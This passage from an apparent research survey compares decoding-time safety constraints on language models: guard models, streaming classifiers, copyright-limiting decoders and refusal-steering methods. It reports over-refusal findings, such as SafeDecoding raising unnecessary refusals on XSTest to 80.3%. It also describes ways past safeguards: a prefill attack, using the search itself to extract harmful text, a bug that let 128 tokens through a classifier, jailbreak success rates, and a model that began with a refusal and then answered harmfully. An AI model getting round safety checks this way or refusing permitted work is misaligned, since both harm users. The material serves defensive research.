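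They also tried the three expected claims as the constraint, which gave the decoder the same claims used for grading. Vicuna's score rose from 26.3% to 41.5%, but LLaMA-2's fell from 50.3% to 48.5% even with this advantage.

None of this tests a ban on false statements. As Tu and colleagues acknowledge, the measure rewards true claims in an answer but doesn't penalise false ones. An answer with three correct facts and three invented ones would get full marks. Enforcing the ban would require checking each claim as the model completes it, and the result would depend on whether a suitable document was available.

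The method took 4.8 seconds per keyword sentence, while beam search took 1.5 seconds. For each long answer, the method took 63.2 seconds and beam search took 22.1. The method was still much faster than NeuroLogic A*esque, which reached similar keyword coverage when Tu and colleagues implemented it themselves.

### Programs and reward models in one search

Huang and colleagues developed DeAL, a lookahead decoder that can pursue programmatic objectives, which a short program checks, and learned objectives, which a reward model scores. They trained three small reward models on pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. One model scores harmlessness, one scores helpfulness, and one scores both together.

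Programmatic objectives can check finished text exactly, but the decoder can only choose among the candidates that the model proposes. In the test with ten-word summaries, Huang and colleagues also ran the decoder without mentioning the limit in the prompt. Falcon-7B-instruct met the limit in 44% of these summaries, compared with 73% when the prompt mentioned it. The share of summaries faithful to the article fell to 0.48, from 0.79 with the prompt alone. They found that the model's five most probable continuations seldom included the start of a good short summary, so the decoder had to choose among bad ones. When the prompt also mentioned the limit, the share of faithful summaries was 0.72, which was not statistically significantly different from 0.79.

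How well a learned objective works also depends on the prompts. With the same model and decoder, the harmlessness reward made every answer to the openly malicious questions in the HarmfulQ set harmless, but on the HH-RLHF harmlessness prompts it raised the share of harmless answers only from 0.40 to 0.57. Those prompts often mix a reasonable request with a harmful one, although the reward model had trained on the same kind of data.

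Intervening before the model finished its answer mattered. When Huang and colleagues instead let the model finish several answers and picked the one with the highest harmlessness reward, only 40% of the chosen answers to HarmfulQ were harmless, about the same as with no intervention. All the finished candidates might be harmful, which would leave no harmless one to pick.

Huang and colleagues also tried a simple attack that starts the model's reply with words that appear to agree to the harmful request. Under this attack, a safety instruction raised the share of harmless answers from 0.17 to only 0.20, while the decoder raised it to 0.73. They describe this as a preliminary test against a weak attacker. They also point out that someone with access to the token probabilities can use the same search to make a safety-trained model produce harmful text, which they did in all four examples they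 tried.

### Deciding when to intervene

Rejecting harmless text may make an answer less helpful or less coherent. Einbinder and colleagues designed value-filtered decoding (May 2026) to limit how often such rejections happen. Their trained classifier estimates V, which is Φ when the constraint is general harmlessness.

The decoder samples one token and keeps it if the estimate of V is at least a threshold c. If not, it samples up to 39 more candidates and keeps the first that passes. If all 40 fail, it uses the one with the highest estimate, so a token below the threshold can still reach the user. The decoder does not roll back tokens it has already chosen.

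A safe answer may pass through a point where it looks dangerous, such as a warning that begins by describing a poison. If the decoder intervenes there, the intervention is unnecessary. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with exact values of V and a prompt to which the base model answers safely with probability p, the chance of intervening in a safe answer is at most

c / (1 − c) · (1 − p) / p

With p = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1, the bound is 1/81, or about 1.2%. With a threshold of 0.5 it is 11%.

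The proof tracks the probability of the text so far among unsafe answers, divided by its probability among safe ones. This ratio starts at 1 and changes as the answer grows. Among safe answers, its expected next value equals its current value, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches m is at most 1/m. When p is 0.9, V falls below 0.1 only if the ratio exceeds 81.

In practice V is estimated, so the proof no longer applies. Einbinder and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold c. They collect safe answers that the base model wrote unaided, record the lowest estimate of V in each, and choose the highest c that would have interrupted no more than a permitted share, α. For HH-RLHF they had about 860 safe answers, so with α at 5%, c may interrupt up to 42 of them. The chance of an unnecessary intervention in a new safe answer is then at most 5%, however poor the classifier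 is.

This guarantee assumes that the calibration answers and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mixture of prompts in no particular order. A service that calibrates on everyday questions and then opens to medical staff would lose the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only unnecessary interventions, so a useless classifier can meet it by rejecting almost nothing. Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering can't make answers less safe on average, but their proof requires exact values of V and at least one acceptable token at every step.

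They also argue that estimation errors affect a threshold less than they affect reweighting. If a decoder multiplies each probability by exp(10 · V) and the estimates are off by up to 0.1, the resulting distribution can differ from the intended one by as much as 0.46, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. With a threshold, the same errors change nothing unless a token's true value lies within 0.1 of c. If many values lie that close, the threshold can be less reliable than reweighting.

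With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the filter gave the best balance of safety and helpfulness among four decoding methods on BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. It did not have this advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF, although its answers stayed much closer to the base model's. In one dataset, BeaverTails, the classifier was weaker on the opening of an answer. It identified 53% of unsafe answers from the first quarter of their text and 71% from the second quarter.

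All three datasets tested the same broad constraint, defined by the instructions given to the model that labelled the answers. Those instructions count an answer as unsafe if it contains a slur, even as an example of what not to say, or if it explains criminals' tactics in usable detail, even to help people protect themselves. The filter therefore learned to reject some warnings and quotations as well as abuse. Einbinder and colleagues list handling several objectives at once as future work.

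### What a new constraint requires of the checker

The work of adding a constraint varies enormously between these systems.

| System | What the operator supplies | Constraints tested |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSafeGuard | Examples of violations and a suitable threshold | Toxicity, copying |
| Tu and colleagues | A description or document, and a weight | Keywords, toxicity, factual answers |
| DeAL | A program or reward model, and a weight | Keywords, length, harmlessness, helpfulness |
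| Value-filtered decoding | 80,000 to 120,000 labelled answers, a new classifier and a calibration set | General harmlessness |

The options that require less effort create other difficulties. Suppose a hospital wants to prevent its assistant from identifying patients. It could give LLMSafeGuard a few hundred example sentences that identify patients, but "Mr Hale in bed six has hepatitis" is probably close in meaning to "patients in this ward often have hepatitis". A similarity threshold that blocks the first may also block the second, and raising it would let other disclosures through. A one-sentence description of the constraint has a similar weakness, because it gives the language model no information about who Mr Hale is or whether the reader is his doctor. For this constraint, the checker needs the patient list and the reader's identity, which none of the four systems provides for.

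The checker must also be accurate on unfinished text, and it needs to be more accurate when the model proposes violations more often. Suppose a checker passes 95% of acceptable candidates and 5% of violations, and the decoder keeps drawing candidates until one passes. If 1% of candidates are violations, about 0.05% of accepted candidates will be violations. If a prompt raises the share of violations among candidates to 90%, about 32% of accepted candidates will be violations. An operator who tests a new checker on ordinary prompts will therefore underestimate how many violations get through when users try to provoke the model.

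## Checkers that read the rule as text

Most of the checkers described so far need a program, a trained classifier or a collection of examples for each new constraint, but a policy-reading guard model needs only a written rule. It is a language model that takes a policy and a text in its prompt and checks whether the text breaks the policy, often after writing out its reasoning. If an operator adds a sentence to the policy and the model applies it correctly, the method has transferred to a new constraint without new training. Tu and colleagues' decoder also used a one-sentence description, but it only measured how probable that sentence was after the text, whereas a guard model can work through conditions and exceptions.

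Older guard models have fixed categories of harm, such as violence and self-harm, which OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls "prebaked". These standard lists omit much of what a particular business cares about, such as refunds. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which a tribunal held responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake.

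The wording of a rule can also reverse the verdict on the same behaviour. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies guards for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. An agent that tries and fails to delete a record has broken a rule against attempting deletions but not a rule against completing them.

### Training a model to follow any policy

A general chat model can judge text against a policy if the prompt asks it to. Specialised guards train on thousands of different policies, so that they learn to apply whichever one the prompt contains. Hoover and colleagues built their training set, DynaBench, as follows:

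1. People wrote about 500 rules, and language models helped expand these to 5,000. Examples include "Do not give discounts" and "Do not discuss religion".
2. The researchers combined the rules into 40,000 policies, some with more than 80 rules.
3. Language models wrote conversations between a user and a company's assistant, some of which broke the policy.
4. GPT-4o labelled each conversation against one rule at a time, because general models judge single rules best. A conversation failed if it broke any rule.

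Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a sample of 743 of the harder examples. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models on an equal mixture of these conversations and conventional safety data, and named the result DynaGuard.

Feng and colleagues trained their guard, AdaGuard, on 10,939 examples that include deliberate contrasts. Some keep the record of an agent's actions and change the policy, while others keep the policy and change the actions. A model can't succeed just by recognising actions that look dangerous, because the same actions appear with different verdicts.

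In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models that read a policy as text, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The model card *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* claims that the model generalises because it interprets the operator's own policy.

### Accuracy on policies absent from training

Hoover and colleagues tested this ability on 543 new conversations, with rules that were not in the training set. They also ran six benchmarks of familiar harms. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged texts that are real violations with the share of violations that the model catches.

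| Model | Familiar harms (average) | Unseen written policies |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, with no guard training | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1 | 73.1 |

LlamaGuard3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner do well on the fixed harms they were trained on. They do far worse on written policies than Qwen3-8B, a general model, even though the researchers supplied the policy as a custom category to the guards that accept one. DynaGuard-8B loses only eight points.

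In another experiment, training Qwen3-4B only on conventional safety data raised its score on the WildGuard harm test from 41.0 to 79.6, but its score on unseen policies only from 26.7 to 33.3. Training it only on DynaBench raised the harm score to 68.0 and the unseen-policy score to 75.4. Training on many specific rules therefore carried over to general harm much better than the reverse. Learning to reason seems to account for part of the gain on harm. A version that learned only to give verdicts, with no reinforcement learning, scored about the same on unseen policies (75.9) but only 53.2 on harm.

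In one of the subtler test conversations, a gym's assistant must not reveal members' appointment times. A user asks for morning slots if a named member has a session on a certain day, and afternoon slots otherwise. The assistant offers morning slots, which reveals the appointment without mentioning it.

DynaGuard-8B's errors vary enormously with the type of policy:

| Type of policy | Error rate |
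|---|---|
| Requires factual knowledge | 73.4% |
| Has rules with several clauses | 60.7% |
| Requires counting | 53.4% |
| Specific to an industry | 1.4% |
| Involves a long context | 0.0% |

Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so the model shows no useful ability on policies that require facts, counting or several clauses. Under one counting rule, the assistant must transfer a customer who has said "representative" four times, but not before. The 543 conversations cover 16 types, with about 34 per type on average, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 1.4% and 73.4% is far too large to be noise.

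OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports much lower figures, but on a stricter measure. The models receive several policies at once, and a text counts as correct only if they get the verdict right for every policy. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%. If errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or 93% with ten. On two public sets of familiar harms, the larger model's F1 scores were 82.9 and 79.3. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies the multi-policy test used or whether the models had trained on them, so the result doesn't establish how well they handle unseen rules.

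### New rules or familiar ones in new words

Keeping training and test rules separate stops a model from memorising the answers, but a test rule may still closely resemble a training rule. The people who wrote the first DynaBench rules could choose from 204 industries and from topics such as discounts, returns and privacy. The very low error rate on industry-specific policies may partly reflect that coverage.

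Another team's policies are a harder test. Feng and colleagues ran four models on both teams' test sets: both guards, GPT-5.2, and Qwen3Guard-Gen, a guard with fixed categories. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. About half the examples in each set are violations, so a model that always gave the same verdict would score about 50%.

| Model | AdaptiveSafety (the AdaGuard team's set) | DynaBench |
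|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 58.9 | 51.9 |

DynaGuard scores 16 points lower on AdaptiveSafety, the other team's test set, and loses more than half of its lead over guessing. This drop may overstate how hard new rules are, because AdaptiveSafety includes records of agents using tools, while DynaGuard was trained on conversations. AdaGuard scores 12.7 points lower on the DynaGuard team's test set.

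The best evidence of real transfer is the comparison between AdaGuard and the model it was trained from. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 2.25% of the violations in DynaBench, even with each policy in its prompt. AdaGuard-8B, which Feng and colleagues trained from that model on their own dataset, caught 74.9%. Rewording alone can't easily explain the improvement, since a different team wrote the DynaBench rules for a different purpose. Feng and colleagues still caution that the evaluation "does not establish zero-shot transfer", meaning success on a new task with no examples of it.

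Hoover and colleagues also tested a very different kind of rule. They used instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of requirements that a program can check, as policies. When DynaGuard detected a violation, they passed its explanation to another model, Ministral-8B, which then tried again. Ministral's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%, while feedback from three other guards left it unchanged or slightly lower.

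These results show transfer beyond reworded rules, but mainly to rules that a model can apply by comparing the policy with the text. Adding a rule to the policy doesn't make the model count reliably or supply the facts it needs to apply that rule, though an operator can write some of those facts, such as a price list, into the policy. For a word limit, a short program is exact and uses less compute.

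### Judging an unfinished answer

All these tests use complete texts, conversations or records. A decoding-time safeguard has to judge a growing prefix, which may look better or worse than the complete answer.

Suppose a policy says "give no individual medical dosage". A user with back pain writes that forum members keep telling them how much ibuprofen to take, and asks what to do. The table shows three possible answers, each cut off partway.

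| Answer so far | Verdict on the prefix | Continuation | Verdict on the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen is sold in tablets of 200 mg and 400 mg, and | Acceptable | the leaflet gives the daily limit. | Acceptable |
| For back pain like yours, I'd take 600 mg every | Violation | six hours. | Violation |
| For back pain like yours, take 800 mg every four hours. | Violation | Ignore posts like that, because their authors don't know your medical history. | Acceptable |

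The answer about tablets mentions two quantities but recommends neither, so a good policy reader should pass it where a pattern for doses would not. The 600 mg answer is already a violation. The 800 mg answer looks like one too, until its next sentence presents the dose as an example of advice to ignore. A checker that stops before that sentence blocks a useful warning. If the software holds each sentence until the next one arrives, the checker can judge all three answers correctly, but the user waits longer, and a correction two sentences later would still come too late.

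A checker that wrongly passes a prefix can catch the violation at the next check, although the user may have read part of it by then. If it wrongly stops the answer, the correction never appears. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming safeguards, counts an answer as unsafe if the checker triggers at any point, so a long answer creates many chances for a false alarm, much as using several scorers does.

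Repeated checking is also slow. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) simulated it by resubmitting the whole answer so far to Qwen3Guard-Gen after every 32 tokens. A 512-token answer then needs 16 checks, which together process 4,352 answer tokens, counting repeats. A 1,024-token answer needs 32 checks and 16,896 tokens, so doubling the length almost quadruples the work. A guard that writes out its reasoning before each verdict takes longer still.

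OpenAI limits the delay in its own products by using smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its policy reader examines. In some cases the policy reader runs asynchronously, so the user sees the text before the check finishes. Even a short delay can matter. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited people to attack a safeguard for Anthropic's Claude models. A software error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one attack that exploited this at first appeared to defeat the whole system.

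### Qwen3Guard-Stream

Qwen3Guard-Stream adds small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. They classify the text after every token without rereading it. They cover eight fixed categories: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal data, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive falsehoods and copyright violation. Text is rated safe, controversial or unsafe, and an operator can decide whether to block controversial text. There is no category for medical dosages, and adding one would require training.

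Zhao and colleagues produced training data by dividing their written policy into detailed topics and having language models generate prompts for each. The prompts included matched pairs, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard wouldn't learn to flag the word "make". Several Qwen models then voted on whether each text was safe.

A streaming checker also has to learn where the harm begins. For each prefix of an unsafe answer, the researchers had various models write continuations. They marked a token as the start of the harm only if at least 85% of the completed answers were unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the prefix itself unsafe. The second condition is there because a harmless opening may almost always lead to harm. In the dosage example, "For back pain like yours, I'd take" might nearly always lead to a dose, but it doesn't contain one, so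 the label would change only when the number appeared.

This procedure can't resolve the 800 mg answer. Because the finished answer is acceptable, all its tokens would be labelled safe in training. If the same opening were followed by more dosing advice, the tokens from the number onwards would be labelled unsafe. The guard can therefore learn only which continuation is more common.

In tests, the guard flags an answer only after two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial, which reduces false alarms. Its F1 scores average about two points lower than those of the version that reads complete answers. People marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and the first flagged token fell within that sentence in about 86% of them. Zhao and colleagues warn that errors may rise when early wording is ambiguous or the text differs from the training data. They also connected the guard to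 a system that rolls back unsafe text and tries again. On prompts meant to provoke harm, the share of safe answers from Qwen3-4B rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers also start from written rules, but the model learns them in training and doesn't read them while it checks an answer. The rules, called a constitution, list restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, they restrict advice on purifying certain chemicals and permit explanations of school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues used a language model that had no safety training to write questions and answers for each category. They then added translations, paraphrases, known attack techniques and ordinary harmless text.

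After every token, the output classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. Like FUDGE, it is trained by giving each prefix the label of the whole answer. The system stops the answer if the prediction passes a threshold. Because the system can't undo a stop, later training uses the highest prediction so far, which trains the classifier to raise its estimate only when it is confident.

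False alarms fell sharply as the system developed. A prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version for chemical weapons alone raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It also cut the share of successful attacks in an automated test from 86% to below 5%. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader set of weapons, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%, so the method transferred to another constitution without keeping the same false-alarm rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a later system that refuses 0.05% of production traffic and adds about a fortieth as much computation as a single classifier that reads the question and answer together.

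All these rates come from general traffic, where few people ask about dangerous chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions. A medical service would regularly get borderline questions about dosage, so a dosage rule there could produce false alarms at a much higher rate.

They also compared the trained classifiers with a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without written reasoning or 32 examples. The trained classifiers used a smaller model but blocked more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run than any prompted version. OpenAI likewise finds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its policy reader. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends reading the policy directly when a topic is highly nuanced, when developers have too few examples to train on, or when good, explainable labels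 matter more than speed. A dosage rule may well be nuanced and short of examples, but speed is essential if the checker has to stop a dose before the user reads it.

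## Keeping the output close to a safer model

The decoders in this family use a second language model that already avoids the unwanted content, whereas a guard model needs a written rule. At each step, both models compute probabilities for the next token, and the decoder combines them so that the output stays close to what the second model could have written.

### Combining two sets of probabilities

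The simplest combination is a weighted average. If the main model gives an insult a probability of 0.6 and the safe model gives it 0.0001, an average with equal weights is about 0.30. Other decoders use a weighted geometric mean:

p(y) = p_main(y)^w · p_safe(y)^(1−w) / Z

Here w is the weight on the main model, between 0 and 1, and Z rescales the results to sum to 1. With w at 0.5 and a neutral word as the only alternative, the insult's probability drops to about 0.01. A geometric mean keeps a token likely only if both models give it a reasonable probability, whereas an average keeps any token that has a high probability under either model.

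Developers can obtain the safe model in several ways. For copyright, they can train one only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, propose splitting the training data in two, so that each protected work appears in only one half, and training a model on each half. For any protected work, one of the two models was therefore not trained on it. For dangerous requests, developers can tune a copy of the main model to refuse them, or use a chat model that another company has already trained to refuse.

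### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues also define a formal standard for how close is close enough. To prove copyright infringement in the United States, a claimant must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. The standard, near access-freeness, compares a model with one that had no access. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C and every prompt x,

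Δ( p(· | x) ‖ safe_C(· | x) ) ≤ k

where safe_C is a model trained without C and Δ is a measure of divergence between two distributions. The definition tolerates any copying that the safe model would also do. If a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for it back, both models will repeat it, and the standard doesn't count this against p.

The strength of the guarantee depends on which divergence is used for Δ. Maximum divergence is the largest value of log₂(p(y) / safe(y)) over all possible outputs y. If it is at most k bits, no event can be more than 2^k times as likely under p as under the safe model. KL divergence is the average of the same logarithm over outputs drawn from p, so a few outputs can far exceed the limit if the rest stay below it. The table gives the highest probability each limit allows when k is 3 bits for the whole answer.

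| Event | Under the safe model | Maximum divergence of 3 bits | Average divergence of 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular long passage | 1 in a billion | 8 in a billion | About 12% |
| An insult somewhere in the answer | 5% | 40% | About 84% |

Under the maximum limit, the passage stays extremely rare, but the insult may become common. The limit allows up to a multiple of the safe model's failure rate, so it protects only against content that the safe model almost never produces.

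The average limit doesn't protect even the passage from being copied. A model could copy it in 12% of answers and otherwise match the safe model. The log ratio of the two models' probabilities would be about 27 bits for each copy, but the average would still be 3 bits. Vyas and colleagues prove a better bound for cases where the log ratio rarely strays far from its average. If it stays within a fraction ε of the average except with probability δ, the event's probability is at most 2^((1+ε)k) times its probability under the safe model, plus δ. In the example δ is at least 12%, so this bound doesn't rule out the copying.

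*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) criticises near access-freeness as a definition, proving that a model can satisfy it and still enable verbatim copying. The paper accepts that the standard may give useful protection in many natural settings. It also cites Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that the standard is wrong on the law.

### Anchored Decoding step by step

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, turn the standard into a decoder for ordinary language models. The operator chooses an allowance k for each token, and the decoder then repeats four steps:

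1. Both models read the prefix and compute their probabilities for the next token.
2. The software works out how much KL divergence from the safe model this step may use.
3. If the main model is already within that limit, the decoder uses its probabilities unchanged. If the limit is zero, it uses the safe model's. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the two, with the highest weight w that stays within the limit.
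4. The decoder samples a token and deducts the divergence it used from the budget.

He et al. prove that, of all the distributions within the limit, this geometric mean is the closest to the main model by KL divergence at each step. The table shows the effect of the weight when a main model that has memorised a novel gives the novel's next word a probability of 0.96, while the safe model gives it 0.04 and prefers another word. He et al. use natural logarithms, so one unit of divergence is about 1.44 bits.

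| Weight on the main model | Memorised word | Other word | Divergence from the safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 2.92 |

With a limit of 1, the decoder would choose a weight of about 0.51 and write the memorised word about half the time. To copy a long passage, it would have to choose memorised words repeatedly.

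A fixed limit would waste the allowance at steps where the models already agree, so the decoder carries the unused part forward. The limit for the nth token is

max(0, n · k − divergence used so far − prefix debt)

The prefix debt adjusts the budget to the prompt. For each token of the prompt, the software takes the logarithm of the main model's probability divided by the safe model's, and the debt is the average of the five largest positive values. The opening of a famous novel produces large values because the main model predicts the words much better than the safe model does. If k is 1 and the debt is 3, the first three tokens come from the safe model alone. If the debt is 0 instead and each of the first three steps uses 0.2, the fourth can use up to 3.4.

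In He and colleagues' tests, copying clustered near the start of the answer, so they apply the debt there. But their prompts were excerpts from books, which made immediate copying likely. An answer that opens with 150 easy tokens builds up an allowance that could let a memorised passage through later, and these tests provide little evidence about that case.

The formal guarantee uses KL divergence by default, so it is the weaker kind, based on averages. The total divergence for an answer never exceeds k times the maximum length, whichever tokens the decoder samples, but each step's contribution is an average over possible tokens. He et al. defend this choice by arguing that courts look for substantial similarity, not a single high-probability token. They also offer a version that uses maximum divergence, which caps each token's probability at a multiple of the safe model's. This version gave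 a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy.

Even the stricter version permits large increases in probability at the settings they tested. The smallest k was 0.1 per token, which gives a 200-token answer a budget of 20. In natural units, that allows an event to become up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as under the safe model. A passage with a one-in-a-billion probability could then appear in almost half of answers. A 50-token passage in which each token has a probability of 0.1 under the safe model starts at 10⁻⁵⁰, so its probability would remain negligible. The proof therefore gives a useful limit for long passages and tight budgets, but the evidence for other cases is experimental.

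### Copying, fluency and factual precision

He and colleagues tested six pairs, matching each of three large models with each of two safe ones. The safe models were Comma 7B and their own TinyComma 1.8B, which they trained on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text. Combining token probabilities requires the two models to share a vocabulary, and only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B do. For the other five pairs, the software converts each model's predictions into next-byte probabilities and applies the same method byte by byte.

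They measured copying on excerpts from 16 novels still under copyright. Their six measures cover two kinds of word overlap, shared three-word sequences, the total length of copied runs of at least six words, and the longest copied run in words and in characters. (Copied plots need different measures.) For each measure m, they calculated how much of the gap between the main and safe models the decoder closed:

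(m_main − m) / (m_main − m_safe)

Using the safe model as the target makes sense because any two pieces of English share some phrases.

He and colleagues measured factual precision by having the models write biographies and calculating the share of claims that web search results supported. A language model rated fluency from 1 to 5. The table gives factual precision, then fluency, for settings that closed at least 75% of the copying gap. TokenSwap, the comparison method with the highest factual precision for most pairs, takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" and "of" from a small model.

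| Main model | Safe model | Safe model alone | TokenSwap | Anchored Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | TinyComma 1.8B | 0.09, 3.0 | 0.44, 3.77 | 0.53, 4.02 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Comma 7B | 0.16, 4.1 | 0.49, 3.90 | 0.52, 4.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | TinyComma 1.8B | 0.09, 3.0 | 0.37, 3.80 | 0.48, 4.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Comma 7B | 0.16, 4.1 | 0.42, 3.98 | 0.49, 4.30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | TinyComma 1.8B | 0.09, 3.0 | 0.47, 3.75 | 0.56, 4.43 |
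| Llama 4 Scout | Comma 7B | 0.16, 4.1 | Below 75% | 0.56, 4.46 |

The decoder keeps much of the main model's knowledge, since the biographies it writes are several times as accurate as the safe model's. MemFree, the mask on copied sequences, closed 75% of the gap for only one pair, with a factual precision of 0.37 and a fluency of 3.18. He and colleagues built MemFree's list from retrieved passages because they didn't know what the main models had trained on, so the list was incomplete. An instruction not to reproduce copyrighted text never closed 75% of the gap.

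The second model slows generation only slightly when it is small. With Llama 3.1 70B and TinyComma, generation took about 1.1 times as long, and the first token arrived after 196 milliseconds instead of 181.

A more serious drawback is that the decoder can't distinguish a memorised novel from an obscure fact. In both cases, the large model assigns much higher probability to the words than the safe model does, so the budget suppresses both. He and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as safe models improve. They also warn that the safe model may have learned quotations from protected works, because openly licensed text such as blog posts may contain them.

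### Models tuned to refuse

For harmful requests, the safe model is usually one that refuses. *SafeDecoding* (2024) describes a decoder that pairs the main model with an expert, a copy tuned for safety, and blends their probabilities for tokens that both rank highly. This is meant to raise the probability of a refusal, which is often among the likely openings even when a harmful reply is more likely.

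The method did well against four jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. On Vicuna, the attacks succeeded 88% to 100% of the time without the defence and at most 4% of the time with it. On Llama 2, they succeeded 2% to 32% of the time without it and at most 4% with it. A "universal" expert performed about as well as the original, which suggests an operator may not need a separate expert for each model.

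In *SafeInfer*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) tested SafeDecoding on Llama 2 and found that it raised the share of unnecessary refusals on XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution, from 17.8% to 80.3%. (Their definition of this rate mentions full compliance, presumably a slip for full refusal.) Scores on general knowledge fell by only about one point, so a test of ordinary ability would not have revealed the increase in refusals.

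Banerjee and colleagues' own method, SafeInfer, steers away from a harmful model. It starts with activation steering, which averages the main model's internal activity over about 100 prompts that show safe replies to harmful questions, then adds the result to one layer during generation. For the decoding stage, they fine-tuned a model of the same family on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. At each step, SafeInfer takes the higher of the two models' probabilities for every token and rescales these values to sum to 1. It then subtracts 0.99 times the result from the main model's distribution, so tokens that the harmful model favours lose the most.

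SafeInfer introduces HarmEval, a set of about 550 questions written from companies' usage policies, and reports results for 11 kinds of harm. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged unethical before and after the method is applied.

| Category | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 14 | 0 | 44 | 40 |
| Child abuse | 16 | 0 | 34 | 24 |
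| Malware | 34 | 0 | 52 | 48 |
| Physical harm | 20 | 4 | 34 | 26 |
| Economic harm | 34 | 0 | 42 | 36 |
| Political campaigning | 20 | 2 | 28 | 24 |
| Privacy violation | 26 | 2 | 36 | 34 |
| Tailored financial advice | 26 | 2 | 38 | 28 |
| Fraud and deception | 28 | 0 | 46 | 34 |
| Hate, harassment, violence | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Adult content | 14 | 0 | 26 | 20 |

The method protects Llama 2 in every category, but its protection of Mistral is weak and uneven despite similar training data. Each category has roughly 50 questions, so the fall in Mistral's privacy violations amounts to about one answer. Activation steering alone made Mistral worse, raising its average from 35% to 46%, so the protection came from the decoding stage.

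HarmEval also favours the method because it supplied the demonstrations and the harmful model's training questions as well as the test questions. Banerjee and colleagues kept only questions that Perspective API gave a toxicity score of at least 0.7, so even the privacy questions sound toxic. A polite request for somebody's home address would probably have been excluded. Results on other datasets are more persuasive. On TechHazardQA, which covers dangerous uses of technology, the rate for Llama 2 fell from 47% to 3% for cybersecurity and from 52% to 11% for biotechnology. For Mistral, the rates in the same categories fell only from 72% to 50% and from 74% to 56%.

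SafeInfer caused much less over-refusal than SafeDecoding. SafeInfer raised the over-refusal rate on XSTest from 17.8% to 20.1% for Llama 2 and left it at 5.2% for Mistral. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics fell by less than half a point on both models.

### Borrowing safety from another model family

Fine-tuning a model on medicine or finance can erode its safety training, and the operator may have no safer model with the same vocabulary. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) designed AlignBeam, released in June 2026, for this situation. It borrows refusals from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model:

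1. The software converts the safe model's 50 most probable tokens to text and looks for a single token in the main model's vocabulary with the same text. By default it drops those without one.
2. It averages the two models' probabilities for the tokens that remain, with equal weights.
3. It starts three answers with the three most probable tokens and extends each one in the same way, up to six tokens.
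4. The main model finishes the three answers alone, and a small language model picks the least harmful.

Mixing stops early because refusals usually begin in the first few words. This keeps specialist knowledge intact, but only the final choice constrains the rest of the answer. One mathematics model wrote a refusal in its first six tokens and then gave the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens for that model.

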